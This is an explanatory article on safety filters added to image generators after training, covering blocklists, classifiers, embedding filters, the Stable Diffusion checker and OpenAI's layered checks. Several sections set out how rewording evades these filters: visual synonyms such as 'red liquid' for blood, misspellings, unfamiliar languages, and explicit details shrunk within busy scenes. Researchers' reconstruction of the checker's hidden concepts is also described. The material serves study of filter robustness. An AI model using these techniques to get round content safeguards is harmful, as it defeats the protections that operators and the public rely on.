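# Safety filters added to image generators after training: how they work and how well they withstand rewording

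## What are the stages of making an image from text, and where can a request be stopped?

An image generator is a machine-learning model that turns a written request, called a prompt, and sometimes an uploaded picture into a new image. These models reached the wider public in 2022 with DALL·E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, and their use is now routine. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people make 4 billion images a week with the company's tools alone.

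Some requested images are illegal to make, and some break the rules of the service that runs the generator. Developers can change the model itself so that it produces such images badly or not at all. They can also leave the model unchanged and add separate checks on the prompt before generation starts or on the image before the user sees it. How much protection each approach gives depends on where in the process it acts.

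### From prompt to picture

Stable Diffusion and most of its successors are diffusion models. *Rewriting Without a Rewriter* (2026), a paper on how generators handle prompts, divides such a model into three parts: a text encoder, a network that produces the image in compressed form, and a component that converts between the compressed form and pixels.

The first stage is the text encoder, a language model already trained on text. It turns each word or fragment of a word in the prompt into a long list of numbers called an embedding. Training places embeddings with similar meanings close together, so "a crimson bike propped on a rock wall" ends up near the original sentence although the two share few words. The rest of the model works only from these numbers.

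An image generator starts with random noise, like the static on an untuned television. Its neural network repeatedly estimates the noise in the image and subtracts a little of that estimate. The network learns to do this during training, when developers add noise to captioned pictures and have it estimate what they added, penalising the squared difference between the estimate and the truth. The generator works in small steps because removing all the noise at once is extremely hard, as Schramowski, Brack and colleagues explain in *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2022). Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues put the usual number of steps between 25 and 1,000 in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021).

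Nothing so far makes the static turn into a bicycle. The prompt's embedding does that, by feeding into the network's intermediate layers at every step. Most systems also amplify its influence with a simple piece of arithmetic. At each step the network makes two estimates of the noise: N₀, which ignores the prompt, and Nₚ, which takes it into account. The system then uses

N₀ + s × (Nₚ − N₀)

where s is a number that the operator sets, typically no higher than 20. When s is greater than 1, the formula exaggerates whatever difference the prompt made, and the result follows the prompt more closely.

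The model denoises a compressed version of the picture, because denoising every pixel is slow and takes a lot of computation. The textbook *Generative Models* (2026) gives dimensions for the first Stable Diffusion series that work out to 16,384 numbers for a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, compared with 786,432 colour values in the full image. The last component, the decoder, expands the compressed version into pixels in a single pass. The finished picture can be checked only after this step.

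Newer generators keep this plan but change the parts. According to the documentation for OpenVINO, a software toolkit, Stable Diffusion's text encoder had 123 million parameters (the numbers, or weights, set by training) and its denoising network had 860 million. The paper *Lens* (2026) describes a generator of the same name that takes its text features from a language model with 20 billion parameters. An encoder this strong lets a generator trained only on English captions follow prompts in other languages. Lens also adds a "Reasoner" that rewrites vague requests into detailed prompts before they reach the text encoder.

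This kind of rewriting is common in generators that people use through a chatbot. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes how users talked to the language model GPT-4, which then wrote the prompt for the image model. The rewriting was mainly meant to improve the pictures, for example by adding a setting and a mood to a request for "a bicycle". It also helped apply policy by removing the names of public figures and describing branded objects generically. OpenAI conceded that it could also change the meaning of a request, sometimes by adding people nobody had asked for.

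Two years later the company moved image generation into the chat model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) presents image generation as native to GPT-4o, and OpenAI contrasts the new autoregressive system with DALL·E, a diffusion model. An autoregressive model builds its output as a sequence, predicting each piece from the pieces before it, much as a chatbot produces a sentence. The Decoder reports that more recent systems from OpenAI and Google reason about a request before they generate an image, and can search the web while they do so. The text the user typed may therefore differ from the text that reached the image model, and a safety check on only one of them can miss what is in the other.

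### Five places to act

Developers can first intervene before training, by removing sexual or violent pictures from the data so that the model has fewer of them to learn from. Filtering the data for an existing model means retraining it, which for Stable Diffusion takes more than 150,000 hours on a high-end graphics processor, according to *NSFW-Classifier Guided Prompt Sanitization for Safe Text-to-Image Generation* (2025). OpenAI also loosened its broadest data filters for DALL·E 3 because they disproportionately removed pictures of women. A model trained on filtered data can still produce unsafe images. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) removed every training picture that any of four automated judges had flagged, and 13.6% of the resulting model's test images still counted as unsafe.

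Developers can also change a finished model's weights by training it further. One such method, concept erasure, is meant to stop the model from drawing a chosen subject.

The sampling process, the step-by-step removal of noise, offers a third opening. Schramowski and colleagues extended the arithmetic above with an extra term. Their method makes one more noise estimate at each step, this time for a written list of unwanted themes such as violence and nudity, and the system then uses

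N₀ + s × (Nₚ − N₀ − G)

where G is zero in the parts of the picture where the prompt is not leading towards those themes, and pushes the other way in the parts where it is. The method can leave the first few steps alone, so that the overall composition survives and only details change. It needs no further training and no outside classifier. The price is that it depends on what the model has already learned about the unwanted themes, which *Beyond the Safety Tax* (2025) counts as a weakness against new kinds of harmful request. Other methods intervene at the same stage by different means. *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025), for instance, proposes adjusting the prompt's embedding while the picture is taking shape.

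The remaining places to stop a request are the prompt and the finished image. A prompt filter checks the request before the model generates anything, either by matching it against a blocklist of words or by passing it to a classifier. An output filter checks the image after the decoder has produced it. Large services use both. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes checks on the request before it goes to the image model, a second check on all the text and images that the image tool receives, and a final check on the result. The second check covers uploaded photographs, which matter because a harmless photograph and a harmless-looking instruction can together produce a malicious edit.

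Safeguards at the five places can also work together. When DALL·E 3's output filter detected a sexually suggestive picture, the system resubmitted the prompt with a flag that steered sampling away from whatever had triggered the filter.

### Added or built in?

A safety measure is an added filter if removing it would let the model generate the image from the same prompt. Such a filter sits outside the generator's weights and blocks a prompt or an image. A weight-level measure has no separate check to remove, because the developers changed the training data or trained the model further.

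Stable Diffusion's developers did not exclude training pictures that the dataset's compilers had marked as possibly inappropriate. Instead, they released the model with an output filter. Schramowski and colleagues took prompts whose images the filter had blocked and tried them on lexica.art, a website that had recently begun to offer image generation. The site produced the images, apparently without any restriction. Stable Diffusion is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download and run it, and whoever does so can choose whether to use the filter, while ChatGPT users cannot.

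The test shows only where a measure sits, not how well it works. A weight-level measure can be impossible to switch off and still fail some of the time, as the 13.6% that Friedrich and colleagues found shows.

Researchers classify sampling-time guidance in different ways. *Beyond the Safety Tax* groups it with further training as an "internal" defence, while *When Safety Collides* (2026) gives it a category of its own. By the removal test it counts as an added measure, as easy to remove as a filter, because the same weights will draw the picture if the term G is deleted. Unlike a filter, it alters the picture instead of blocking it, so a lawful user with a borderline request gets no refusal and may not notice the change.

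Much the same is true of a language model that rewrites requests. The Reasoner in Lens is a separate component that a developer can replace without retraining the image model. *Rewriting Without a Rewriter* instead builds the effect of a rewriter into the text encoder by training a small set of extra weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. A developer can restore the original encoder by leaving out the extra weights. The distinction between a check in a model's weights and one outside the model is even less clear in chat systems. When ChatGPT declined to write a prompt for DALL·E 3, the refusal came from the language model's weights but was external to the image model. That distinction mostly disappears when a single model both holds the conversation and generates the images.

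### What counts as a miss

Each service sets the rules its filters enforce. OpenAI tests its current generators with prompts in categories that include sexual content, violence and gore, hate, extremism, self-harm and politics, and it lists deceptive political or sexual images of real people as violations. The strictest prohibition is on sexual images of children. Runway's *Our Approach to Child Safety* sets out a permanent account ban for any sexualisation of children and, where appropriate, a report to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American body that collects such reports.

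In other cases, filters differ in what they are meant to block, so an image that counts as a miss for one may be acceptable under another's rules. Schramowski and colleagues offered their method in four strengths because, they argued, a professional artist and a four-year-old need different settings. Standards can also differ within one company. OpenAI treated nudity in a medical setting as a violation when it tested DALL·E 3, but the "sexual" category in its *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), a guide to its free moderation model, covers content meant to arouse and excludes sex education and wellness.

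That moderation model returns a score for each category alongside a yes-or-no flag. Many filters work from such scores and block anything that scores above a set threshold. A lower threshold blocks more permitted requests, while a higher one lets more prohibited requests through. As an invented example, suppose a service receives 1,000 requests, of which 50 are truly prohibited and 950 are permitted, and its filter scores each one between 0 and 1.

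| Threshold | Prohibited requests blocked (of 50) | Recall | Permitted requests blocked (of 950) | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 30 | 60% | 5 | 0.5% |
| 0.7 | 40 | 80% | 19 | 2% |
| 0.4 | 47 | 94% | 95 | 10% |

Recall is the share of prohibited items that the filter catches. A false positive is a permitted item that it blocks. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.4 catches 17 more prohibited requests but blocks 90 more permitted ones. At the lowest setting, the filter lets 90% of permitted requests through, yet two thirds of the requests it blocks are false positives because permitted requests far outnumber prohibited ones.

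Moving the threshold reduces either missed images or false flags but increases the other. A better classifier can reduce one with little increase in the other. OpenAI's initial version of DALL·E 3's output filter for sexually suggestive images caught 88.9% of them on one test set and wrongly flagged 22.3% of the harmless pictures. After OpenAI improved the training settings, cleaned the labels and added some specially constructed training pictures, the filter caught 88.1% and wrongly flagged 10.4%.

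However, each recall figure applies only to the test that produced it. OpenAI also tested the DALL·E 3 filter on 64 difficult pictures, many of which had only a small offensive area. The first version caught one, and the final version caught 50. Recall also depends on how the test determines which items are truly prohibited. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports that the image check caught 598 of 685 violating pictures, a recall of 87.3%. An automated grader identified those 685 by consensus over ten judgements, so the figure excludes any violations the grader missed.

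An average detection rate can also hide large differences between groups. In November 2026 OpenAI published test results for a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, pointed out that in these results the classifier's main signal caught about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported.

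## How does a filter decide which prompts and images to block?

A filter reduces a prompt or a picture to something simpler that a program can test against a rule, such as a match with a word list or a score between 0 and 1. Anything the reduction leaves out cannot affect the decision. For instance, a match with a word list does not depend on the rest of the sentence. A prompt filter runs before the picture exists, so it cannot check the picture itself.

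### Word lists

A blocklist is the simplest prompt filter. The program searches the prompt for any listed word or name and blocks the prompt if it finds one. A blocklist needs no training, and an operator can add a name at once. OpenAI kept blocklists in several categories for DALL·E 3 and extended the public-figure blocklist after an early trial in which more than 100,000 requests produced about 3,500 images containing a public figure.

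Keyword matching compares letters and ignores the surrounding words, so a list that contains "shoot" blocks a request for a bamboo shoot. If the program also matches letters inside longer words, it can use "murder" on the list to catch "murdered" in a prompt, but it also blocks a request for a shooting star.

*Latent Guard* (Liu, Khakzar and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a blocklist works when prompts use synonyms. A language model wrote prompts around harmful concepts such as murder, then made a harmless version of each by changing only the harmful element, so that "a man gets murdered" became "a man gets kissed". The main test used equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, so random guessing would classify half of them correctly. A blocklist of 578 concepts classified 80.5% correctly when the harmful prompts contained the listed concepts, but 54.9% when a language model had replaced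 those terms with synonyms. Some of the synonyms were also on the list, which accounts for part of the small margin over guessing.

### Learning from labelled examples

A trained text classifier reads the whole prompt and returns a score for each category of prohibited content. To build one, developers collect thousands of texts, have people label them as permitted or prohibited, and adjust the model's weights until its scores agree with the labels. The classifier can then score wordings that aren't on any list, quickly and with little compute. It never receives the written policy. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), it infers the rules from what the prohibited examples have in common and how they differ from the permitted ones. When the service changes its rules, developers have to retrain the classifier.

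OpenAI's free moderation model is a classifier of this kind, with 13 categories. The company built its training data from anonymised real texts, expert labels and invented examples. OpenAI reports accuracy as the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average share of flagged texts that belong in a category as the threshold moves from strict to lax. A perfect classifier scores 1. On public test data from 2024, the model scored 0.950 for sexual content but only 0.673 for self-harm instructions and 0.637 for threatening harassment. A service that relies on one classifier for every category therefore gets quite uneven protection.

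The model also accepts pictures, but in seven of its 13 categories, including hate and sexual content involving minors, it assesses only text. The hate category therefore doesn't cover a hateful symbol in a photograph uploaded with an ordinary instruction.

A classifier trained on examples can also pick up accidental patterns in its training data. If many of the hateful texts mention a particular group, the group's name alone may raise the score. To counter this, OpenAI used invented sentences such as "[subject] is selfish", where the subject was either a real group or an object such as a black blanket. The sentence counts as hateful when it describes the group and harmless when it describes the object, so the classifier has to use the combination of words. Adding 69,000 such examples raised an earlier version's average score for detecting hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551.

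### Comparing embeddings

Some filters keep the list of forbidden concepts but compare embeddings instead of letters. A text encoder turns each concept into an embedding in advance. The filter then embeds each incoming prompt, measures its distance from every concept, and blocks the prompt if any distance is below a threshold. In principle this catches synonyms, since words with similar meanings have similar embeddings.

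Ordinary embeddings work badly for this purpose. Liu and colleagues tried CLIP, which places text and pictures in one shared set of embeddings and whose text half serves as Stable Diffusion's text encoder. It correctly classified 62.8% of the prompts with plain wording and 55.7% of those with synonyms. It does poorly because the embedding of a sentence reflects every word in it. "A man gets murdered" and "a man gets kissed" share three of their four words, which makes their embeddings similar.

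Liu and colleagues' filter, Latent Guard, adds a small trained layer on top of the encoder. For each concept on the list, the layer weights the words of the prompt by their relevance to that concept. If the concept is "murder", for example, the word "murdered" gets a high weight and "man" a very low one. Training moves the weighted embedding of each harmful prompt towards its concept and moves that of its harmless counterpart away.

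Given a randomly chosen harmful prompt worded with synonyms and a randomly chosen harmless prompt, the filter scored the harmful one as closer to a forbidden concept about 91% of the time with the counterparts. Without them, it did so 61% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

| Prompt filter in the tests by Liu and colleagues | Correct with plain wording | Correct with synonyms |
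|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | 80.5% | 54.9% |
| CLIP embeddings | 62.8% | 55.7% |
| Latent Guard | 86.8% | 82.8% |
| Language model, asked directly | 74.7% | 76.4% |

Latent Guard is also fast. It reuses the text encoding that the image generator has to compute anyway, so its extra layer adds about a thousandth of a second per prompt to check for 578 concepts. The language model in the comparison took 0.383 seconds.

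Latent Guard had an advantage on these prompts because they came from the same kind of automatic process as its training prompts. It classified 79.4% and 70.1% of prompts correctly on two collections that other researchers had assembled, and even those results relied on thresholds that Liu and colleagues set separately for each collection. An operator cannot do that without knowing in advance what users will type.

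The filter also still relies on a list, so it becomes less accurate when concepts are missing. When Liu and colleagues kept only a tenth of the concepts, accuracy on the first of those collections fell from 79.4% to 54.8%. But the operator can add a concept without retraining anything, whereas a trained classifier would have to be retrained. Liu and colleagues give the example of a newly elected president's name.

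### Rewriting the prompt

A service can also have a language model rewrite a prompt instead of rejecting it, as OpenAI did for DALL·E 3. The language model works from the user's text and the operator's instructions, without a score or threshold. If the rewriting works, the image model receives text without the prohibited element.

Prompt rewriting works only as well as the language model follows its instructions. For DALL·E 3, OpenAI tested several ways to make prompts describe people more specifically and with more variety. The score was 64.0 when ChatGPT rewrote the prompt under carefully tuned instructions, and 75.3 when GPT-4 then rewrote the result. OpenAI launched with the single rewrite because a second would add delay and complexity. The scores are meaningful only relative to each other, but they suggest that a single rewrite left considerable room for improvement.

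Rewriting prompts also cannot stop the image model from adding content on its own. An early version of DALL·E 3 occasionally drew public figures whom the prompt hadn't named. Deleting names from prompts doesn't prevent this, and OpenAI also added an output filter for public figures.

More recent systems can rewrite requests as part of their reasoning. OpenAI says it trained the "thinking" mode of ChatGPT Images 2.0 to turn a prohibited request into a permissible one before generating an image.

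### Reasoning from a written policy

The most capable prompt filters are language models. The simplest approach is to ask a general-purpose model whether a prompt is safe. Liu and colleagues tested one with 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. It did worse than the blocklist on plainly worded prompts, but it did no worse when the prompts used synonyms (see table).

Newer filters also take the service's policy as input. In October 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models that do this, both called gpt-oss-safeguard. Given a written policy and the text to classify, each model writes out its reasoning step by step and then gives a decision. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes how operators can supply their own categories, definitions and thresholds. Operators can change a rule by editing the policy instead of collecting and labelling new examples,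 and developers who disagree with a decision can read the reasoning that led to it.

The models derive from an internal OpenAI tool called Safety Reasoner. OpenAI trained it by giving it policies and texts to judge and rewarding it when its judgements matched those of human experts. OpenAI wanted a model that could apply policies that were not in its training data, whereas an ordinary classifier can apply only the rules implicit in its training examples.

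In tests, gpt-oss-safeguard has a modest advantage over other language models. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* uses the F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of flagged texts that are actually prohibited. On a moderation test from 2022, both versions of gpt-oss-safeguard scored 82.9%, compared with 79.8% for the general-purpose model GPT-5 in its thinking mode. GPT-5 scored slightly higher on a set of users' messages to a chatbot. OpenAI also acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can outperform a model that reasons from the policy.

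Safety reasoning also takes a lot of computing power, as much as 16% of the total in some of OpenAI's launches. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, the company first runs a small classifier with high recall and sends only the material it flags to Safety Reasoner. The reasoning model sometimes runs alongside the service without delaying the reply, so the check may finish after the user has the answer.

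Even a prompt filter that reasons well can be wrong, because it has to predict a picture from a description. OpenAI found that an early version of DALL·E 3 occasionally produced sexually suggestive images from harmless requests, such as one for a person at a picnic, and that prompts flagged by its text filter could produce harmless pictures. Its testers also found visual synonyms, which are harmless words for things that look like prohibited content. Only a check on the picture itself can deal with all three problems.

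### The Stable Diffusion checker

The best-understood output filter is the one released with Stable Diffusion 1.4 in 2022. Its developers published the code but almost no explanation. CompVis' *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker* lists the developer, languages and licence as "More information needed". In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) used the code to work out how the filter operates.

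After the generator finishes a picture, CLIP's image encoder turns it into an embedding of 768 numbers. The checker also stores 17 fixed embeddings, each made from a word or short phrase for something prohibited. CLIP's training places a picture near the text that describes it, so a picture of a nude person should lie near the embedding of "nude". The checker measures this with the cosine similarity between the picture's embedding a and the concept's embedding b:

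cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (|a| × |b|)

Here n is 768, and |a| is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The result is 1 if the two embeddings point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Each concept has its own threshold, between 0.18 and 0.22. If the result for any of the 17 concepts exceeds its threshold, the user gets a black image instead.

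Suppose each embedding had only three numbers, (1, 4, 8) for the picture and (8, 4, −1) for the concept. The top of the fraction is 1×8 + 4×4 + 8×(−1) = 16. Both embeddings have a length of √(1 + 16 + 64) = 9, so the cosine is 16/(9×9), or about 0.198. With a threshold of 0.20, the checker lets the picture through.

Three more concepts, all describing young children, make the check stricter. The checker compares the picture with these before it turns to the other 17. A match lowers all 17 thresholds but does not itself block the picture. Boykis, in *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter*, reproduces the code, which lowers each threshold by 0.01. (Pseudocode in the appendix by Rando and colleagues reverses this rule, but their main text states it correctly.) In the example, the threshold would fall from 0.20 to 0.19, and the checker would block the same picture. The reduction is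 not negligible, because the 17 thresholds differ from one another by no more than 0.04.

The developers had published the 17 concepts only as lists of numbers. They told Rando and colleagues that they did this to spare users the explicit words. Rando and colleagues still recovered 15 of the concepts exactly and came close on the other two, and a list they learned of after publication confirmed the result. All 17 concepts concern nudity or sex. The checker had no concept for violence or gore, so such pictures passed. Violent pictures of children passed too, because the additional rule for children only tightens the thresholds for sexual content.

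The developers chose what to put on the list, and a longer list could have covered these omissions. The errors that come from the embeddings are harder to fix. Rando and colleagues asked for photographs of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, and the checker blocked 8 of 15. When they replaced Trump with Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman", it blocked none. Pictures of Trump happened to lie close to the embedding of "nsfw" (not safe for work). Fifteen pictures are too few for a reliable rate, but the contrast with the other prompts is unlikely to be due to chance. Boykis got a black image when trying to make a picture involving dolphins.

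CLIP learned its associations from a huge number of captioned pictures, and a filter that uses its embeddings inherits any accidental ones. The filter can therefore treat dolphins or one particular politician as indecent without anyone having intended it. The user sees only a general warning and advice to try a different prompt or another random starting point. Stability AI, which released Stable Diffusion, checks both prompts and images in its hosted service and acknowledges that the filter produces false positives. It does not charge for pictures blurred by mistake and asks users to report them.

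### Small details in busy pictures

The checker also misses some of the sexual content it does cover. Rando and colleagues found that explicit material could pass when it made up only part of a larger scene, and in one of their tests it passed about half the time. This happens because the checker uses a single embedding for the whole picture, and everything in the picture contributes to it.

A simplified calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that a picture's similarity to a concept were just the average over its parts, weighted by area. The prohibited part alone would score 0.26, the rest of the scene alone would score 0.12, and the threshold is 0.19. If the prohibited part fills a tenth of the picture, the whole scores

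0.1 × 0.26 + 0.9 × 0.12 = 0.134

and the checker lets it through. The prohibited part would have to fill half the picture to bring the score up to the threshold. Real encoders do not average so neatly, and a striking detail may count for more than its area. But the encoder's training rewards it for matching pictures with captions, and a caption usually describes the main subject.

Lowering the threshold enough to catch the picture in the example would also block many innocent images, because the threshold would have to be below 0.134, close to the harmless scene's 0.12. Rando and colleagues suggested dividing a picture into parts and checking each one, or training the encoder further so that explicit content affects the embedding more.

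A year later, OpenAI addressed the same problem in DALL·E 3 with an output filter for sexually suggestive images that also starts from a CLIP embedding. A small trained model converts the embedding into a safety score. It learns from pictures which features of the embedding matter, instead of relying on how close a picture is to a fixed list of concepts described in words.

OpenAI trained its image filter on a large number of labelled pictures. It first labelled a picture as prohibited if its text filter had flagged the prompt, but this made many labels wrong. To correct them, the company ran the pictures through a Microsoft image-recognition service that estimates how likely a picture is to be suggestive. Staff checked 1,024 pictures by hand to find the score at which a label should change.

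To train its classifier to detect suggestive content in a small part of an image, OpenAI took 100,000 harmless pictures and replaced a region covering a fifth of each with a suggestive picture. It also made a second version of each, with another harmless picture in the same place, because the classifier could otherwise have learned to detect the pasted edges and ignore what was inside them.

The last change came when the filter was in use. The classifier works on a square, so a square from the centre covers only half of a picture that is twice as wide as it is high. OpenAI had the filter score three squares, from the left, centre and right or from the top, centre and bottom, and keep the highest score. This way the filter also checks details near the edges, and a small detail fills a larger share of a square than of the whole picture.

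Together, the changes to the filter raised the share of the 64 difficult pictures it caught from 1.6% to 78.1%. OpenAI's results for successive versions show how much each change contributed.

| Version of the filter | Difficult pictures caught (of 64) | False positive rate on a separate set |
|---|---|---|
| Starting version | 1 | 22.3% |
| Better training settings | 7 | 16.9% |
| Labels corrected with Microsoft's service | 24 | 9.6% |
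| More corrected data | 31 | 10.6% |
| Pasted-in regions | 41 | 10.4% |
| Three squares per picture | 50 | 10.4% |

Better settings and cleaner labels, which came before the pasted regions and extra squares, accounted for 30 of the 49 additional pictures caught and nearly all of the fall in false positives. Checking three squares with the starting version caught only one more picture, because looking more closely at part of a picture helps little if the classifier does not recognise what is there.

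The extra squares did not raise the false positive rate, which is surprising because taking the highest of three scores can only make a filter stricter. The pictures in that test set may have been square, which would make all three squares identical. If so, the false positive rate on wide or tall pictures could be higher than 10.4%.

### One model for text and pictures

This kind of image classifier processes only the generated picture, not the user's prompt or any photograph the user supplied. A text classifier processes only the prompt. Running both does not stop malicious edits that combine a photograph and an instruction that are each harmless alone, because each gets a low score. To catch such a request, a filter has to process the photograph and the instruction together.

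OpenAI has moved towards that in stages. When GPT-4o gained image generation in March 2025, OpenAI relied on the chat model to refuse some requests, and on text and image classifiers to check the prompts. For the finished pictures, it already used a multimodal reasoning model, which takes in pictures as well as text and was specially trained in content policies, alongside dedicated classifiers for child sexual abuse material. OpenAI's *Sora 2*, the system card for its video generator, describes the same combination for finished videos.

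By April 2026, OpenAI was using a safety reasoning model to check both the inputs and outputs of ChatGPT Images 2.0, though ordinary text classifiers still made the first decision on each request. The September system card for Images 2.5 describes language models making that decision too, by evaluating the request against OpenAI's policies.

The safety reasoning model makes the other two checks in Images 2.5, one on the text and any uploaded pictures together and one on the finished picture. OpenAI trained the model to reason about both its policies and the intent behind a prompt. OpenAI released Images 2.6 in November and lists a separate system card for it in *Deployment safety*.

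This design can cover content that the older image classifiers had no category for. When OpenAI tested Images 2.0, it asked for pictures, such as infographics, that might help a novice make dangerous substances. An expert in biological weapons judged that a few of the results were accurate enough to be useful. Such pictures are dangerous because of their labels and instructions, so a filter has to read and assess that text. OpenAI wrote a version of its biological safety policy for images, had the safety reasoning model apply it to all inputs and outputs, and tested the model on 772 pictures of this type.

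Filtering with reasoning takes considerable computation and time. OpenAI's tools produce 4 billion images a week, or about 6,600 a second, and both the input and the result need checking. The fastest version of Images 2.6 can produce a picture in about six seconds, so even a short delay for reasoning is noticeable. By comparison, the Stable Diffusion checker only encodes the picture once and computes 20 cosines.

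A filter like this is also harder for outsiders to examine. Rando and colleagues could reconstruct the Stable Diffusion checker, including the threshold for each concept, because anyone could download it. At the time, they criticised OpenAI for not disclosing which concepts its DALL·E filter blocked. A researcher testing a hosted service today can see that it refused a request, but often cannot tell which check blocked it or how close the decision was.

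Even a model that reads an entire request lacks some relevant facts. An uploaded photograph and the instruction to edit it usually don't show whether the person pictured agreed to the edit. A single request may also look harmless when a series of them would not. For biological risks, OpenAI therefore has other reasoning models and human reviewers examine conversations afterwards, and it suspends some accounts that show a pattern of misuse.

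## Why does rewording get past a filter?

An image generator may draw much the same picture whether a user names what is happening in a scene, describes how it looks, uses slang or switches languages. A prompt filter decides by the wording, so it can block one of these prompts and pass the others.

The same prompt can produce different pictures because each attempt starts from different random noise. If a prompt produces a prohibited picture one time in ten, a filter that judges only the prompt will be wrong on one attempt in ten if it passes the prompt and on nine in ten if it blocks it. Interpreting the text more accurately cannot remove this error.

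### Different meaning, same look

OpenAI's system card for DALL·E 3 reports that testers could ask an early version for "red liquid" instead of "blood". OpenAI concluded that such visual synonyms expose a weakness of input classifiers in particular, and that a service therefore needs several layers of protection.

A filter that processes language well can catch an ordinary synonym, because it means the same thing as the word it replaces. A visual synonym such as "red liquid" only describes how blood looks, and it could equally describe the contents of a chemistry teacher's beaker. OpenAI uses the user's intent to distinguish visual synonyms from harmless prompts that happen to produce a suggestive picture, but the text of a prompt often doesn't reveal that intent.

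Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, turned the idea into a definition with two conditions. Take three prompts: an explicit one, a visual synonym for it, and a harmless prompt worded much like the visual synonym. If e, v and h are their embeddings, the first condition is

cos(v, h) − cos(v, e) ≥ δ

where δ is a positive margin. In other words, the visual synonym lies closer to the harmless prompt than to the explicit one. The second condition concerns the pictures, where the order reverses: the visual synonym's picture moves away from the harmless prompt's picture and towards the explicit one's.

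Suppose a visual synonym has a cosine similarity of 0.80 to a harmless prompt and 0.50 to the explicit prompt. A filter that blocks any prompt with a similarity above 0.70 to the explicit prompt would let the visual synonym through. To catch it, the operator would have to lower the threshold below 0.50, and the filter would then also block any harmless prompt that is at least as similar to the explicit prompt.

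Huang and colleagues also traced when the two kinds of prompt become similar inside Stable Diffusion 1.4. At each denoising step, they compared the network's internal state with its state for a reference prompt describing a bloody scene, on a scale where harmless prompts score 0 and explicit ones score 1. Visual synonyms started close to 0 and moved towards 1 in the intermediate steps. Some movement is expected by definition, since a successful visual synonym has to produce a similar picture. The timing is more informative, because a prompt filter has already accepted or rejected the prompt before this movement begins.

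Explicit prompts and visual synonyms also seem to use the same parts of the network. About a tenth of its attention heads, small units that help carry information from the prompt into the picture, accounted for nearly 70% of the measured link to violent content. In one test, Huang and colleagues mixed harmless prompts with visual synonyms for violence and looked at the 100 strongest responses in the five most important heads. Unsafe pictures accounted for 96 of them, compared with 19 in five randomly chosen heads. With explicit prompts, the figures were 100 and 56. Stable Diffusion 1.4 is an old model, but the same analysis found a small set of such heads in the newer FLUX.1.

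### Four ways to miss a request

Visual synonyms are one of several reasons why a filter misses a reworded prompt, and the reasons call for different remedies.

The simplest reason is that the new word isn't on the list. When Liu and colleagues replaced listed words with synonyms, accuracy fell even more steeply with a second blocklist, of 145 concepts, from 89.5% of prompts classified correctly to 48.2%. A filter that passed every prompt would score 50%, so in the synonym test the blocklist must have blocked a larger share of the harmless prompts than of the harmful ones.

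A second cause is spelling or language that the filter was not built for. A blocklist misses a listed word if one letter is different, and a trained classifier may do badly on a language that was rare in its training examples. These prompts work only if the generator can still recover their meaning. Improving the generator can therefore increase the number of prompts that it follows but an unchanged filter misses. *Lens*, for example, has a strong text encoder that lets it follow prompts in languages absent from its training captions.

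Disguising a word's spelling can hide its meaning from the image generator as well as from the filter. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) tested seven language models on 700 examples of coded wording about COVID-19, at five levels of disguise. Heavier disguise reduced detection, but it also made the models worse at interpreting the terms. The experiment included no human readers or image generators, though the same trade-off should apply to image generators, which cannot draw a term that their text encoder fails to decode. Visual synonyms largely avoid this problem because they are descriptions in ordinary words.

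Some prompts describe an objectionable scene using only harmless words. They may use visual synonyms, or elements that become objectionable only when the generator puts them together. Word lists and comparisons with forbidden concepts are weak against these prompts because nothing in the text resembles a listed word or a forbidden concept. A trained classifier can catch them only if its training examples included similar scenes. A language model may work out what the picture would look like, but its prediction is uncertain because the generator has not drawn the picture yet.

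Finally, the filter may be less capable than the generator. Operators want a quick, inexpensive check, so they usually choose a smaller model for it. That model may miss the meaning of a roundabout description that the generator follows easily. This cause overlaps with the others, but a larger filter might help even when a longer list or more training examples don't.

| Cause of the miss | Blocklist | Embedding comparison | Trained text classifier | Language model with a written policy |
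|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word missing from the list | Misses the prompt | Catches some synonyms | Has no list | Has no list |
| Unfamiliar spelling or language | Misses the prompt | Depends on the encoder's training | Depends on the labelled examples | Copes if it knows the language or can decode the spelling |
| Harmless words, prohibited scene | Misses the prompt | Usually misses it | Misses scenes unlike its examples | May infer the scene |
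| Filter less capable than generator | Always applies | Usually applies | Usually applies | Depends on the size of each model |

An output filter that takes only the picture as input is not affected by the first three causes, because blood in the picture has the same effect on the score whatever the user called it. The fourth cause has an equivalent for images, because a generator may draw small details or legible text that a simpler image classifier cannot recognise.

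Output filters can also fail for reasons unrelated to wording. A filter may lack a category, as with the Stable Diffusion checker, which had no concept for violence. A picture's meaning can also depend on facts outside it. *Community Guidelines and the Language of Eating Disorders on Social Media*, an essay on moderation, discusses a picture that Pinterest gave its users as an example of acceptable content because the focus was on nutrition and fitness. The picture had a caption about healthy meals. The essay asks how a moderator would judge the picture without that caption, since it showed a slender body in black and white, a common style in communities that promote eating disorders. An output filter that receives only the picture has the same difficulty, and it has to treat two identical pictures alike even if one user had a harmless purpose and the other did not.

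### Three decades of word lists

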